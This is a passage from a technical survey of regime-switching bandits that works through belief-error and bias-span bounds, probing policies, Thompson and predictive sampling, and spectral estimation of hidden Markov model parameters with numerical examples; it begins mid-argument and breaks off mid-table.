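The constants are very large. In the running example, L1 is 3,240 and L2 is about 6,481. The player who estimates the switching probability as 0.05 has a transition error of 0.1, because all four entries of the matrix are off by 0.05. The bound on that player's belief error is 648, but the sum of differences between two beliefs cannot exceed 2, and in the table above it is at most 0.2. The bound is useful only when it is below 2, which requires the estimated switching probability to be within about 0.00015 of the true value.

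This bound is useful in a regret proof because it does not grow with the number of rounds and is proportional to the parameter errors, so a learner that halves its parameter errors halves the bound on its belief error. De Castro and colleagues reach the same conclusion for smooth parametric models, where the filter's error is of the same order as the parameter error. How fast a learner can reduce the parameter errors is a separate estimation problem.

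A wrong belief also often loses the player little reward. In the running example, it leads to a wrong choice only if it and the correct belief are on opposite sides of 0.5. The correct belief is then close to 0.5, so the two arms are almost equally good. Suppose A pays many times in a row and then gives a failure, a payout and another failure. The correct belief in regime 1 is now 0.484, which favours B. The player with the wrong switching probability has a belief of 0.636 and stays with A. That belief is off by 0.15, but the expected loss in that round is only 0.019.

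### Slow regimes

The bound worsens quickly as ε falls. The table uses the payout probabilities from the running example and varies only the switching probability, which equals ε when it is at most 0.5.

| ε | Average length of a regime, in rounds | α | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.571 | 218 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.889 | 3,240 | 6,481 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 392,000 | 7.8 million |
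| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 39.9 million | 8.0 billion |

Slow regimes are easier to follow, because a player with 1,000 rounds per regime has far more time to find the better arm than one with ten. The bound shows the opposite pattern because it covers every possible sequence of rewards, including sequences that almost never occur.

Suppose the regime never changes, A's payouts and failures alternate, and the learner puts A's payout probability in regime 1 at 0.82 instead of 0.8. The correct belief returns to 0.5 after every pair. The learner multiplies the odds of regime 1 by 4.1 after each payout and by 0.225 after each failure, so the odds fall by about 8% per pair. After 100 pairs, its belief in regime 1 is about 0.0003. A smaller error of this kind has the same effect over more rounds, so no finite L1 can work for all reward sequences when ε is zero. But in a fixed regime A pays either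 80% or 20% of the time, so 100 payouts in 200 pulls would be extraordinarily unlikely. On typical sequences, both players soon become nearly certain of the right regime.

For moderately slow chains, then, the bound can be far too pessimistic. It also does not apply to chains with a zero in the transition matrix, even if they mix well. If demand at the shop had to pass through a middling period to go from strong to weak, ε would be zero. Having many regimes also weakens the bound, because each row of P sums to 1, so ε cannot exceed 1/M. With ten regimes, ε is at most 0.1 and L2 is at least 32,400.

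Russo and colleagues acknowledge that a positive ε seems a strong assumption. They note, however, that the assumption is common in work on partial observability and that it holds in some applications, such as information gathering. Their method of estimating transitions needs only a weaker condition for each action, but they use the stronger one to control the belief error. Jiang and colleagues also assume a positive minimum for both transition and reward probabilities, and their constants contain the same powers of ε. They build the minimum into their prior, so every model their learner considers satisfies it.

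### The belief as an observed state

A player who knows the parameters can always compute its belief. The belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing arms, because it determines the probability of every future reward under any plan. The hidden-state problem therefore becomes a Markov decision process whose state, the belief, is visible to the player.

From belief b, pulling arm i gives a payout with probability r(b, i), the arm's expected reward, and a failure otherwise. Let b⁺ and b⁻ be the updated beliefs in the two cases. The Bellman equation for the long-run average reward becomes

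ρ* + v(b) = max_i [ r(b, i) + r(b, i)·v(b⁺) + (1 − r(b, i))·v(b⁻) ].

As before, ρ* is the best long-run average reward, and the bias function v compares starting beliefs. Only differences in v matter, since adding a constant to v leaves the equation true. Under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, a solution exists, and a player can act optimally by following a fixed rule that assigns one arm to each belief.

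In the running example, b is the probability of regime 1, and we can set v(0.5) = 0. At b = 0.5, either arm has an expected reward of 0.5, and the next belief is either 0.74 or 0.26, which are equally valuable by symmetry. The equation is then 0.659 + 0 = 0.5 + v(0.74), so v(0.74) = 0.159. The higher value of the next belief makes up for this round's expected reward, which is 0.159 below the average of 0.659.

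In this example, v is largest when the player is certain of the regime and smallest when the player's belief is 0.5, and the bias span is the difference between these two values. A player who starts certain can expect to earn 0.3 more in the first round than one who starts at 0.5, 0.096 more in the second, 0.048 more in the third, and smaller amounts after that. Over all future rounds, these differences add up to a span of about 0.47, less than half of one payout.

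Regret proofs need a bound on the span of v because they use the span to convert errors about beliefs into lost reward. If a learner's probabilities for the next belief are wrong by a total of e, its estimate of future reward is wrong by at most e times the span. While the learner follows one policy within a phase, the changes in v from round to round add up to the difference between its last and first values, so they contribute at most one span per phase.

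### A bound on the span

For any chain with positive ε, Zhou and colleagues prove that the span is at most

D(ε) = 8·[ 2/(1 − α)² + (1 + α)·log_α((1 − α)/8) ] / (1 − α),

where α is the forgetting factor defined above. Their proof starts from a discounted problem, in which a reward k rounds ahead counts β^k times as much as a reward now, for some β below 1. They show that the best discounted total changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in starting belief, and that this multiple does not depend on β. Letting β approach 1 carries the result over to v.

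The main step compares two players who start with different beliefs and pull the same arms. Their later beliefs can differ for two reasons. First, their different starting beliefs still matter even if both see the same rewards, but this effect shrinks in proportion to αⁿ after n rounds. Second, they assign different probabilities to the possible reward sequences. This effect does not fade with n, but it is at most (1 + α)/2 times the original difference, because the chain can move from any regime to any other and the sequences the two players expect must overlap. After enough rounds, the two effects together are smaller than the original difference.

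Let γ < 1 be the factor by which the difference between two beliefs shrinks over such a block of rounds, and let η bound the change in reward within the block per unit of difference between the starting beliefs. If K is the largest change in total reward per unit of difference, then K ≤ η + γK, so K ≤ η/(1 − γ). Two beliefs are at most 2 apart, so the span is at most 2η/(1 − γ), which leads to D(ε).

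In the running example, the proof needs blocks of 55 rounds to guarantee that the difference shrinks by just under 3%. The resulting bound on the span, D(0.1), is about 16,600, while the actual span is 0.47. For small ε, D(ε) grows roughly as 16/ε³, but the actual span in the two-regime example rises only to about 0.83 as the switching probability approaches zero. A player who starts with a belief of 0.5 needs just a few pulls to find the better arm, however long the regime lasts. Zhou and colleagues say that their regret constant may not be tight and that its dependence on some parameters may come from the method of proof.

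Even so, a bound that depends only on ε is useful because a learner plans with estimated models, and a proof has to bound the span of each of them as well as that of the true model. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every transition probability in the models the learner considers is at least ε/2, so D(ε/2) bounds the span of every one. Xiong and colleagues extend the argument to general POMDPs, where each action has its own transition matrix and ε is the smallest entry in any of them. They could not simply assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the belief, as earlier proofs for continuous states did with the state, because Bayes' rule determines how beliefs change.

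### Planning over beliefs is hard

The Bellman equation is much easier to write down than to solve. For general POMDPs, planning is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon and uncomputable over an infinite one. Russo and colleagues call the planning problem intractable, citing Madani's 1999 work on computability.

With two arms and two possible rewards, each round has four possible outcomes. A player who plans by listing every possible history must consider about a million of them to look 10 rounds ahead and about a trillion to look 20 rounds ahead. Different histories usually lead to different beliefs, so the player cannot merge them without approximation.

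The uncomputability result covers all POMDPs, including those whose filters never forget. If ε is positive, similar beliefs have similar values, and a planner can get as close to the optimum as desired by solving the Bellman equation on a fine enough grid of beliefs. The computation required depends mainly on the number of regimes. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two regimes, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and about 4 trillion for ten. The running example needs no grid, because the myopic rule is optimal there.

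An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable model consistent with its data, so it must also search for that model by comparing the optimal rewards of many candidates. The two-regime, two-arm problem has two free transition probabilities and four mean rewards, so trying ten values of each would mean solving a million planning problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest such a grid for small models and say it is unclear whether an efficient method exists for large ones. Thompson sampling avoids this search because it plans for one randomly drawn model at a time.

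Most regret theorems for these problems, including those of Russo et al. and Jiang et al., assume access to a planner and count only the reward lost, not the computation. Such a theorem shows that the rewards contain enough information to approach ρ*, but it does not provide a practical way to compute which arm to pull.

Jiang and colleagues also work out how accurate an approximate planner has to be. Their learner divides the rounds into episodes and follows one planned policy for most of each. If the policy falls short of the best choice in the Bellman equation by at most h per round, the regret grows by at most h times the number of rounds in which the learner follows it. Keeping h below 1 divided by that number limits the extra regret to 1 per episode, or order √T over T rounds, the same order as their regret bound. With a million rounds, their schedule has about 1,000 episodes, which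 grow from about 500 to 1,500 rounds. The planner's error per round would have to fall from about 0.002 to 0.0007 as the episodes lengthen, and approximation would add at most about 1,000 to the total regret.

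## Spending rounds to find out which regime holds

A player who solves the Bellman equation over beliefs will sometimes pull an arm that looks worse because its reward helps show which regime holds. Such a pull, called a probe, differs from exploration in an ordinary bandit, where the learner samples arms to estimate fixed mean rewards.

A learner in a regime-switching bandit has to explore both to estimate the parameters and to find out which regime holds. The mean rewards and the transition matrix are fixed, so every sample stays useful, and the share of rounds spent on estimating them can shrink towards zero. The first algorithm with a sublinear bound sets aside separate phases for this estimation. Knowledge of the current regime, however, goes out of date, within about ten rounds in the running example. Even a player who knows every parameter exactly may therefore have to keep probing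 throughout the game.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose the player knows all the parameters. There are two regimes, and the chain stays in its current one with probability 0.9. A safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky arm gives 1 in regime 1 and 0 in regime 2. The shop owner would face this problem if every customer accepted the low price, and the high price earned twice as much but sold only when demand was strong. The owner would learn nothing about demand from sales at the low price.

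One pull of the risky arm reveals the regime of that round. After a payout, regime 1 has probability 0.9 in the next round, so the player pulls the risky arm again. After a failure, regime 1 has probability 0.1, and a myopic player takes the safe arm. The safe arm gives no information, so the probability of regime 1 in the k-th round after the failure is 0.5·(1 − 0.8^k), which rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.244 and 0.295 and approaches 0.5 without reaching it. The risky arm's expected reward therefore stays below 0.5, and the myopic player never pulls it again. After the first failure, this player earns 0.5 per round, no more than the best fixed arm.

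A player could take the safe arm for n rounds after each failure, then try the risky arm again and stay with it until it fails. Each failure starts a new cycle, and all cycles have the same probabilities, so the long-run average reward is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected cycle length.

- The n safe rounds earn 0.5n.
- The next pull is the probe. It pays with probability q = 0.5·(1 − 0.8^(n+1)).
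- If it pays, each further pull also pays with probability 0.9, so the run contains 10 payouts on average. The expected number of payouts in a cycle is therefore 10q.
- One failure, which earns nothing, ends the cycle.

The average reward per round is

(0.5n + 10q) / (n + 1 + 10q).

| Safe rounds after a failure, n | Chance that the probe pays, q | Expected cycle length | Expected reward per cycle | Average reward per round |
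|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 3.80 | 2.30 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 5.44 | 3.44 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 6.95 | 4.45 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 8.36 | 5.36 | 0.641 |
| 5 | 0.369 | 9.69 | 6.19 | 0.639 |

Each payout earns 0.5 more than the safe arm, and the failure that ends the cycle earns 0.5 less. If the player doesn't wait before probing, a cycle has one payout on average, so the gain and loss cancel. Waiting makes the probe more likely to succeed, but a player who waits too long misses much of regime 1. The best wait is four rounds.

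No other policy does better. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (Liu and Zhao, 2008) studies a radio user who picks among channels that switch between a good and a bad state. To analyze this, Liu and Zhao take one channel and pay the user a fixed subsidy for leaving it alone, which is the same problem as choosing between the safe and the risky arm. They prove that the optimal policy pulls the risky arm exactly when the belief is above some threshold, and their formula for its average reward reduces to the one above. The belief benchmark in this example is therefore 0.641, compared with 0.75 for the state-aware benchmark.

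At the threshold belief of about 0.303, the risky arm's expected reward is also 0.303, but the player is indifferent between pulling it and taking a sure 0.5. The sure reward that makes the player indifferent is called Whittle's index. Here it exceeds the expected reward by almost 0.2, which is the value of the information gained by pulling the arm.

### What the myopic benchmark hides

If a learner estimates the parameters ever more accurately and plays myopically, its regret per round against the myopic belief benchmark can shrink to zero. In this example, it would still lose about 0.141 per round against the belief benchmark, or about 1,410 over 10,000 rounds. Better estimates would not remove this loss, because the calculation assumes a player who already knows the parameters.

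The loss does not depend on the safe arm yielding exactly 0.5. If it yielded 0.49, the myopic player would return to the risky arm after 17 safe rounds and earn about 0.578 per round, while the best waiting rule would earn about 0.636. The loss is larger when regimes change more slowly, because a successful probe leads to a longer run of rewards. If the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.99, that run would average 100 rewards instead of 10. The best rule would then wait 13 rounds and earn about 0.715 per round, while the myopic player would still earn 0.5 after its first failure.

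Probing gives up immediate reward, but the belief benchmark already includes this loss, so it doesn't count as regret against that benchmark. In the original example, the best player probes about 120,000 times in a million rounds and loses 0.164 in expected immediate reward each time.

### When myopic play is enough

Because arms do not affect the regime, the myopic player loses nothing if, at every belief, the arm that looks best now is also at least as informative as every other arm. One arm is at least as informative as a second if a player could reproduce the second arm's signal by adding noise to the first arm's signal.

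The running example meets this condition because its two arms are equally informative. The safe and risky arms do not meet it, because when the belief in regime 1 is below 0.5, pulling the arm that looks better gives no information about the regime.

Myopic play can also be optimal when the arms have separate hidden states. Liu and Zhao show that, for channels with identical transition probabilities, choosing the highest Whittle index is the same as playing myopically. They cite earlier proofs that myopic play is optimal for two such channels, and for any number if a good state is at least as likely after a good state as after a bad one. The player only needs to know which of those two probabilities is larger, not their values. In their simulation of seven channels that differed from one another, myopic play fell well short of the optimum, while the index rule came close.

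### Thompson sampling over regimes

Planning takes a lot of computation, so several algorithms explore without solving the Bellman equation. Hong and colleagues use Thompson sampling for users whose tastes change. Their learner knows the rewards and transitions, so it samples a regime from its current belief rather than sampling success rates. It then pulls the best arm for that regime, sees the reward and updates the belief. If regime 1 has probability 0.3, the learner acts as if it were in regime 1 three times in ten.

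In the safe-and-risky example, this rule returns to the risky arm after a failure. Its average reward, calculated from the times between risky pulls, is about 0.610 per round, which is much better than myopic play but 0.031 below the belief benchmark. The learner pulls the risky arm about as often as the best player does, but at worse times. It leaves the arm immediately after one in ten payouts and pulls it again immediately after one in ten failures.

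In the running example, where probing has no benefit, Thompson sampling over regimes earns about 0.60, against 0.659 for myopic play. This loss would fade if the hidden state were fixed, because the learner would become certain of it. Since the state keeps changing, the learner never becomes certain and the loss continues at a constant rate.

The waste can be much larger. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a choice between two coins, each of which pays a dollar when it lands heads. The first lands heads with probability 0.99. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and is replaced in each round with probability 0.99. This is nearly the safe-and-risky problem, with a much better safe arm and a regime that switches in almost half of all rounds. One toss reveals the second coin's type,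 but by the next round that coin has almost certainly been replaced. The best policy is to always toss the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents a round. Thompson sampling picks the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents a round on average. With many short-lived coins, of which only 1% land heads, it earns at most 2 cents.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to "information durability", meaning how long a reward remains useful for predicting later ones. In their alternative, predictive sampling, the learner draws a sequence of future rewards from its beliefs. It then calculates each arm's expected current reward, assuming that sequence will occur, and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. If an arm's state changes quickly, its future rewards are little help in estimating its present one, so the estimate stays near the arm's average. For the second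 coin, the estimate always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, and the learner never tosses that coin. When rewards do not change over time, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling behave identically.

Predictive sampling has a regret bound of order √(K·T·Δ), where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the total information that successive rewards add about later ones. If the regime keeps switching at a fixed rate, Δ typically grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Regret here is measured against a player who sees all future rewards before choosing, a much stronger benchmark than the belief player.

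### What the Thompson sampling bound assumes

Hong and colleagues measure regret against the state-aware benchmark, averaged over the random sequence of regimes. With S regimes, their bound for a known model is of order

T^(2/3)·√(S·L·log T),

where L is one plus the expected number of switches, bounded by 1 + pT if p is the largest probability of leaving any regime. To prove it, they analyse a different learner that keeps only the regimes consistent with its last few rewards. They count every round shortly after a switch as a total loss, then transfer the result to Thompson sampling.

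If p is fixed, L is proportional to T and the bound grows as T^(7/6), faster than the largest possible regret. In the running example, with 10,000 rounds and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is about 63,000, although no player can earn more than 10,000. The bound is sublinear only if the number of switches grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that changes are rare in many applications. For a chain with fixed transition probabilities, no proof could remove the problem entirely, because regret against the state-aware player grows at least linearly.

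### Choosing informative arms on purpose

Thompson sampling over regimes pulls only arms that are best in some regime. An arm that is never best can still be the quickest way to identify the regime. *Information-Gathering in Latent Bandits* (Galozy and Nowaczyk, 2022) adds a rule for using such arms, again assuming that the learner knows the rewards and transitions.

Their learner normally plays the best arm for the most likely regime. It considers a probe only when the entropy of its belief is at least 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It then scores each arm by dividing a measure of how distinctive the arm's reward distribution is by the square of the arm's average shortfall in reward. Next, it simulates play with and without probing the highest-scoring arm, over roughly the time it expects before the next switch. It probes only if the simulated gain exceeds the most that one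 bad pull could lose.

Their basic test shows why this can pay.

| | Mean reward in regime 1 | Mean reward in regime 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 0.5 |
| Arm 3 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

Arms 1 and 2 are so noisy that 200 pulls typically shift the odds between the regimes to only about 2.7 to 1. One pull of arm 3 reveals the regime. That pull yields about 0.475 less reward than guessing between the first two arms, but knowing the regime then gains 0.025 per round, which makes up the loss after 19 rounds. In a fixed regime, the probing learner had clearly lower regret than Thompson sampling, which never pulls arm 3. Its advantage was smaller when the regime switched about every 200 rounds. When the switches came exactly every 200 rounds, the learner had almost no further regret between its early probe and the first switch, but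 it did worse in later stretches because it was slow to probe again after a switch.

Galozy and Nowaczyk also tested five regimes with five arms, one of which was informative but had the lowest reward in every regime. The gain was modest when any regime could follow any other, but much larger when the regimes formed two separate branches, because one early probe ruled out a branch. Thompson sampling took about 600 rounds to catch up.

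Simulations on MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million film ratings, ran for 1,000 rounds with 20 films and five regimes. Probing again lowered regret, but the ratings already distinguished the regimes fairly well. The simulations of high-regret probes therefore used randomly drawn noise levels for the films and required the informative films to have above-average regret. These tests show that probing helps when suitable arms exist, but they give little evidence of how often real catalogues contain such arms.

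The rule also has theoretical weaknesses. With two regimes, entropy reaches 1 bit only when both are equally likely. After a failure in the safe-and-risky example, the belief never quite reaches equal odds, so in exact arithmetic this learner would never probe and would earn 0.5, like the myopic player. The distinctiveness score compares each arm with the other arms in the same regime, but a probe is useful if the same arm gives different rewards in different regimes. An arm with an unusual reward that never changes could therefore score highly and reveal nothing about the regime. The simulation should then reject it, but the learner would not consider the next arm. A later approach avoids scoring single arms by using recent rewards from several arms together to identify the regime.

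### When the model is only partly known

Hong and colleagues also treat a learner that starts with a prior distribution over the rewards and transitions, estimated from past data. In each round it draws a regime and a reward model together and plays the best arm for that pair. The regret bound gains two terms linear in T, δT and εT, where the prior's mean rewards are off by more than ε with probability at most δ. They call the bound overly conservative because the learner keeps correcting its model during play. They had earlier found similar terms for a fixed hidden state when the model stays wrong, a case where linear regret is unavoidable in the worst case.

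Drawing from the exact distribution would require summing over every possible history of regimes, so in practice their learner follows a limited number of simulated histories, called particles, and weights each by how well it fits the rewards. It then pulls the arm with the highest weighted average reward. With many particles, that average is close to the arm's expected reward under the learner's beliefs, so the algorithm they tested is closer to myopic play than to the random draws in their theorem.

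Their main test also used MovieLens 1M. They estimated a model from half of the ratings and generated rewards from the other half, filling in missing ratings statistically. Each simulated "superuser" lasted 2,000 rounds and switched among the tastes of five real users about every 400 rounds. In each round the learner recommended one of 20 films. Across 100 superusers, both of their algorithms earned more than standard bandit algorithms that restart when they detect a change, especially early on. The version that kept correcting its model overtook the other in the long run. Although the ratings came from real people, the switches were simulated, and a typical run had only about five stretches of stable taste. The test supports using an approximate model when regimes last for hundreds of rounds, but it did not include regimes as short as those in the running example.

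*Latent Order Bandits* (2026) assumes less prior knowledge. The learner knows only the possible rankings of the arms in each hidden state, not their mean rewards, and the state is fixed. If the state could switch, a ranking would still identify the best arm in each regime, but the learner would have to estimate the reward probabilities from its own pulls to update its belief by Bayes' rule.

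## Learning the regimes from rewards alone

A learner that starts without a model has to estimate both the mean rewards and the transition matrix from its own pulls. Each arm's long-run payout rate is not enough to determine them. In the running example, A pays in half of its pulls, but it would also do so if it paid with probability 0.9 in one regime and 0.1 in the other, or if there were no regimes and it always paid with probability 0.5.

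Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021) explain in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* that if the hidden states are independent from round to round, many different sets of reward distributions, mixed in the right proportions, produce exactly the same data. A Markov chain usually removes this ambiguity because it makes neighbouring rewards correlated.

### Three rewards in a row

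Suppose the learner pulls only A. Let a and b be A's payout probabilities in regimes 1 and 2, and let w be the long-run share of regime 1. Let p and q be the probabilities of leaving regimes 1 and 2, and let λ = 1 − p − q. The four unknowns a, b, w and λ determine four averages the learner can measure. A deviation is a reward minus the long-run average.

| Average | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
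| Reward | w·a + (1 − w)·b | 0.5 |
| Product of deviations one round apart, c₁ | w(1 − w)(a − b)²·λ | 0.072 |
| Product of deviations two rounds apart, c₂ | w(1 − w)(a − b)²·λ² | 0.0576 |
| Product of three consecutive deviations, c₃ | w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)(a − b)³·λ² | 0 |

Pairs of neighbouring rewards determine only the first two rows. Payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with a switching probability of 0.275 would produce the same mean of 0.5 and covariance of 0.072, so pairs cannot distinguish large reward differences between short regimes from smaller differences between longer ones.

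Triples of rewards can determine the payout and switching probabilities. Dividing c₂ by c₁ gives λ = 0.8, and dividing c₁ by λ gives w(1 − w)(a − b)² = 0.09. Since c₃ is zero, w must be 0.5, so a − b is 0.6 or −0.6. The payout probabilities are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and both switching probabilities are 0.1.

The rewards can't determine the sign of a − b because they don't determine which regime is number 1. Swapping the two regimes' labels, along with their rewards and transitions, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. This is harmless within one estimate, since the arms keep their names and the learner uses the regime labels only in its own calculations. But a learner that averages two estimates must first match their labels, because averaging estimates with opposite labels would lead it to conclude that A gives a reward with probability 0.5 in both regimes.

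With real data, the averages contain sampling noise. If the learner pulls A for n rounds, this method estimates the average switching probability with a standard error of about 1.6/√n, which is 0.016 after 10,000 rounds. Knowing a and b beforehand would reduce it only to about 1.5/√n in this example.

### When the parameters cannot be recovered

A model is identifiable if no other permitted model, except one that only relabels the regimes, gives the same distribution of observations. Zhou and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that the transition matrix P be invertible and that no regime's list of mean rewards be a weighted combination of the other regimes' lists.

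With two regimes, P is not invertible exactly when p + q = 1. The chain then draws each round's regime independently of the previous one, and λ, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all zero. In the running example with p = q = 0.5, the rewards from both arms would look like fair coin flips, and no amount of data would be enough to recover the reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

A third regime, in which both arms pay with probability 0.5, shows what goes wrong under the other condition. In this regime, each arm's chance of paying is the average of its chances in regimes 1 and 2. A learner certain of regime 3 would therefore predict the same next reward from either arm as a learner split evenly between regimes 1 and 2. The methods below cannot distinguish these two cases, but longer reward sequences can. If each regime lasts with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to either of the others with equal probability,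 two pulls of A both pay with probability 0.33 in the split case and 0.25 in regime 3.

The second condition is therefore stronger than identifiability requires. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that distinct reward distributions are enough if P is invertible and the chain is ergodic, meaning it can reach every regime and does not cycle with a fixed period. Zhou and colleagues' version also requires at least as many arms as regimes, although the calculation above recovered two regimes from one arm. That calculation worked because the two regimes' distributions over payout and failure, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), are linearly independent.

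Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, note that most known conditions for identifiability are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that violates them may still be identifiable. They prove that an algorithm using polynomial memory can always decide whether a model with finitely many states and outcomes is identifiable. For some simply described families of models, however, the strict version of the problem is coNP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely.

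Some of these failures don't reduce the reward a learner can collect. If two models give the same reward probabilities for every sequence of arms, every policy has the same expected reward under both, so a learner that picks the wrong model loses nothing. With p = q = 0.5, for example, past rewards don't help to predict the next regime, so the belief benchmark equals the fixed-arm benchmark. Identifiability still matters for the regret proofs because they bound lost reward in terms of parameter errors.

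Near-failures are expensive for anyone who needs the parameters. Abraham and colleagues study two states and one fixed set of outcomes, without a choice of arms. They let δ be a lower bound on p and q, ε a lower bound on |1 − p − q|, and ζ a lower bound on the distance between the two outcome distributions. To estimate these distributions to within E, a learner needs a number of observations of order

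1 / (δ²·ε⁴·ζ⁴·E²).

Halving ε or ζ therefore multiplies the data needed by 16. For the switching probabilities, halving ζ can multiply it by 64. Abraham and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds near the limit where the parameters become unlearnable, so the data requirement comes from the problem, not from a poor estimator.

### Spectral estimation

The calculation with one arm and two regimes extends to many arms and regimes, with matrices and three-way tables replacing single numbers. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn hidden Markov models whose parameter matrices have singular values bounded away from zero. A matrix's smallest singular value measures how close its columns are to being linearly dependent. Without such a condition, the problem is computationally hard under standard cryptographic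 assumptions. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) developed the approach that Zhou and colleagues adapt to bandits.

1. The learner pulls a uniformly random arm in each round. The pair of arm and reward then depends only on the current regime, as in a hidden Markov model without choices.

2. It records each round as a vector y_t with one entry for every combination of arm and reward. The entry for what happened is 1 and the rest are 0. In the running example the entries stand for "A pays", "A fails", "B pays" and "B fails". The average vector is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) in regime 1 and (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) in regime 2. These averages are the columns of a matrix O.

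3. It takes three consecutive vectors, y_{t−1}, y_t and y_{t+1}, and computes how often each pair of outcomes occurs at each spacing. Given the regime in round t, the three vectors are independent, so each one is a separate noisy view of that regime.

4. The three views have different averages. If the regime in round t is m, the average of y_t is column m of O, while the average of y_{t+1} is column m of OPᵀ, because the regime may have changed. Call this second column B_m. Using the pair frequencies, the learner transforms y_{t−1} and y_t so that their averages also become B_m.

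5. It averages the products of the transformed vectors. In the limit of infinite data, the two-way and three-way tables are

M₂ = Σ_m w(m)·B_m ⊗ B_m and M₃ = Σ_m w(m)·B_m ⊗ B_m ⊗ B_m,

where ⊗ forms all products of entries.

6. It decomposes M₃ to find the vectors B_m, then uses the pair frequencies again to recover the columns of O. The mean reward μ(m, i) is the number of arms times the entry for "arm i pays" in column m. Because the matrix with columns B_m equals OPᵀ, solving this equation gives P.

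In the running example, B₁ is (0.37, 0.13, 0.13, 0.37). This is 0.9 times the first column of O plus 0.1 times the second, so the first row of P is (0.9, 0.1).

The two-way table M₂ alone does not determine the vectors B_m. In the running example, A's payout probability in the next round is 0.74 if the current regime is 1 and 0.26 if it is 2, and each regime has a share of 0.5. Two regimes with probabilities 0.98 and 0.38 and shares 0.2 and 0.8 would give the same mean and variance. If B's probabilities mirrored A's, M₂ would also be the same. The three-way table distinguishes the two cases because the distribution of payout probabilities is skewed in the second.

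Decomposing a general three-way table is intractable, but M₃ has a special structure. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2012) uses the second moments to make the unknown vectors perpendicular. It then finds them with a power method, which repeatedly applies the table to a trial vector and rescales the result. The paper also proves that small errors in the table cause only small errors in the answer.

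Zhou and colleagues give an error bound for the whole procedure, based on the analysis by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues. For n random pulls, once n exceeds a threshold N₀, with probability 1 − δ and after relabelling,

‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ C₂·√( log(6(S² + S)/δ) / n ),

where S is twice the number of arms. The mean rewards satisfy the same bound with a different constant. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pulls. A bandit learner has just one long run of dependent observations, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extend the probability bounds to such data, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the chain to settle before counting. The appendix of *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) also extends an earlier analysis of spectral learning to a single run.

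With the general mixing bound that Zhou and colleagues suggest, C₂ in the running example is about 15 billion, whereas the direct calculation with A alone had an error of only a few units divided by √n. C₂ is so large because it contains high powers of the inverse singular values, which accumulate as errors propagate through the inversions and the decomposition. The bound proves that the error shrinks at rate 1/√n, but it is too loose to help decide how long a real learner should explore.

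### Why the arms have to be random

Step 3 requires the outcomes of the neighbouring rounds to be independent given the regime in round t. A player that chooses arms by its belief violates this requirement. A simpler rule, staying after a win and switching after a loss, shows why. If the player pulls A in regime 1, it next pulls A after a win and B after a loss, so the next vector depends on this round's reward even when the regime is known. The tables M₂ and M₃ then mix the effects of the regimes with those of the player's rule.

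Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the player to memoryless policies. These policies create dependence only through the latest observation, and analysing the rounds around each action separately removes that dependence. A belief depends on the whole history, so belief-based policies allow no similar separation. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the parameters only from rounds in which arms were chosen at random. In the running example, each of these rounds adds 0.159 to the expected regret against the belief benchmark. A later estimator can use data from belief-based policies when the reward distributions are known.

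### When the reward distributions are known

The problem is much easier if the learner already knows each arm's reward distribution in each regime and only has to learn the transition probabilities between regimes. *Switching Latent Bandits* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2024) studies this case. For example, a company might have learned the reward distributions from past customers or a simulator, then entered a new market where demand changes at a different pace.

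Let W(m, n) = w(m)·P(m, n) be the long-run share of consecutive rounds in which regime m is followed by regime n. If the learner pulls arms i and j in succession, the probability of rewards r and s is the sum over m and n of

Pr(r | m, i) · Pr(s | n, j) · W(m, n).

The reward probabilities are known, so each such equation is linear in the unknown shares. In the paper's notation, the full set of equations is d = Aw, where the vector d lists the probabilities of all reward pairs, the vector w lists the entries of W, and the matrix A (unrelated to arm A) contains products of the known probabilities. The learner replaces d with observed frequencies and solves for w by least squares. It then divides each row of W by its sum to get the corresponding row of P.

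For the running example, suppose the learner pulls A twice in succession 1,000 times.

| Rewards | Equation for the probability | True probability | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.64·W₁₁ + 0.16·W₁₂ + 0.16·W₂₁ + 0.04·W₂₂ | 0.322 | 0.330 |
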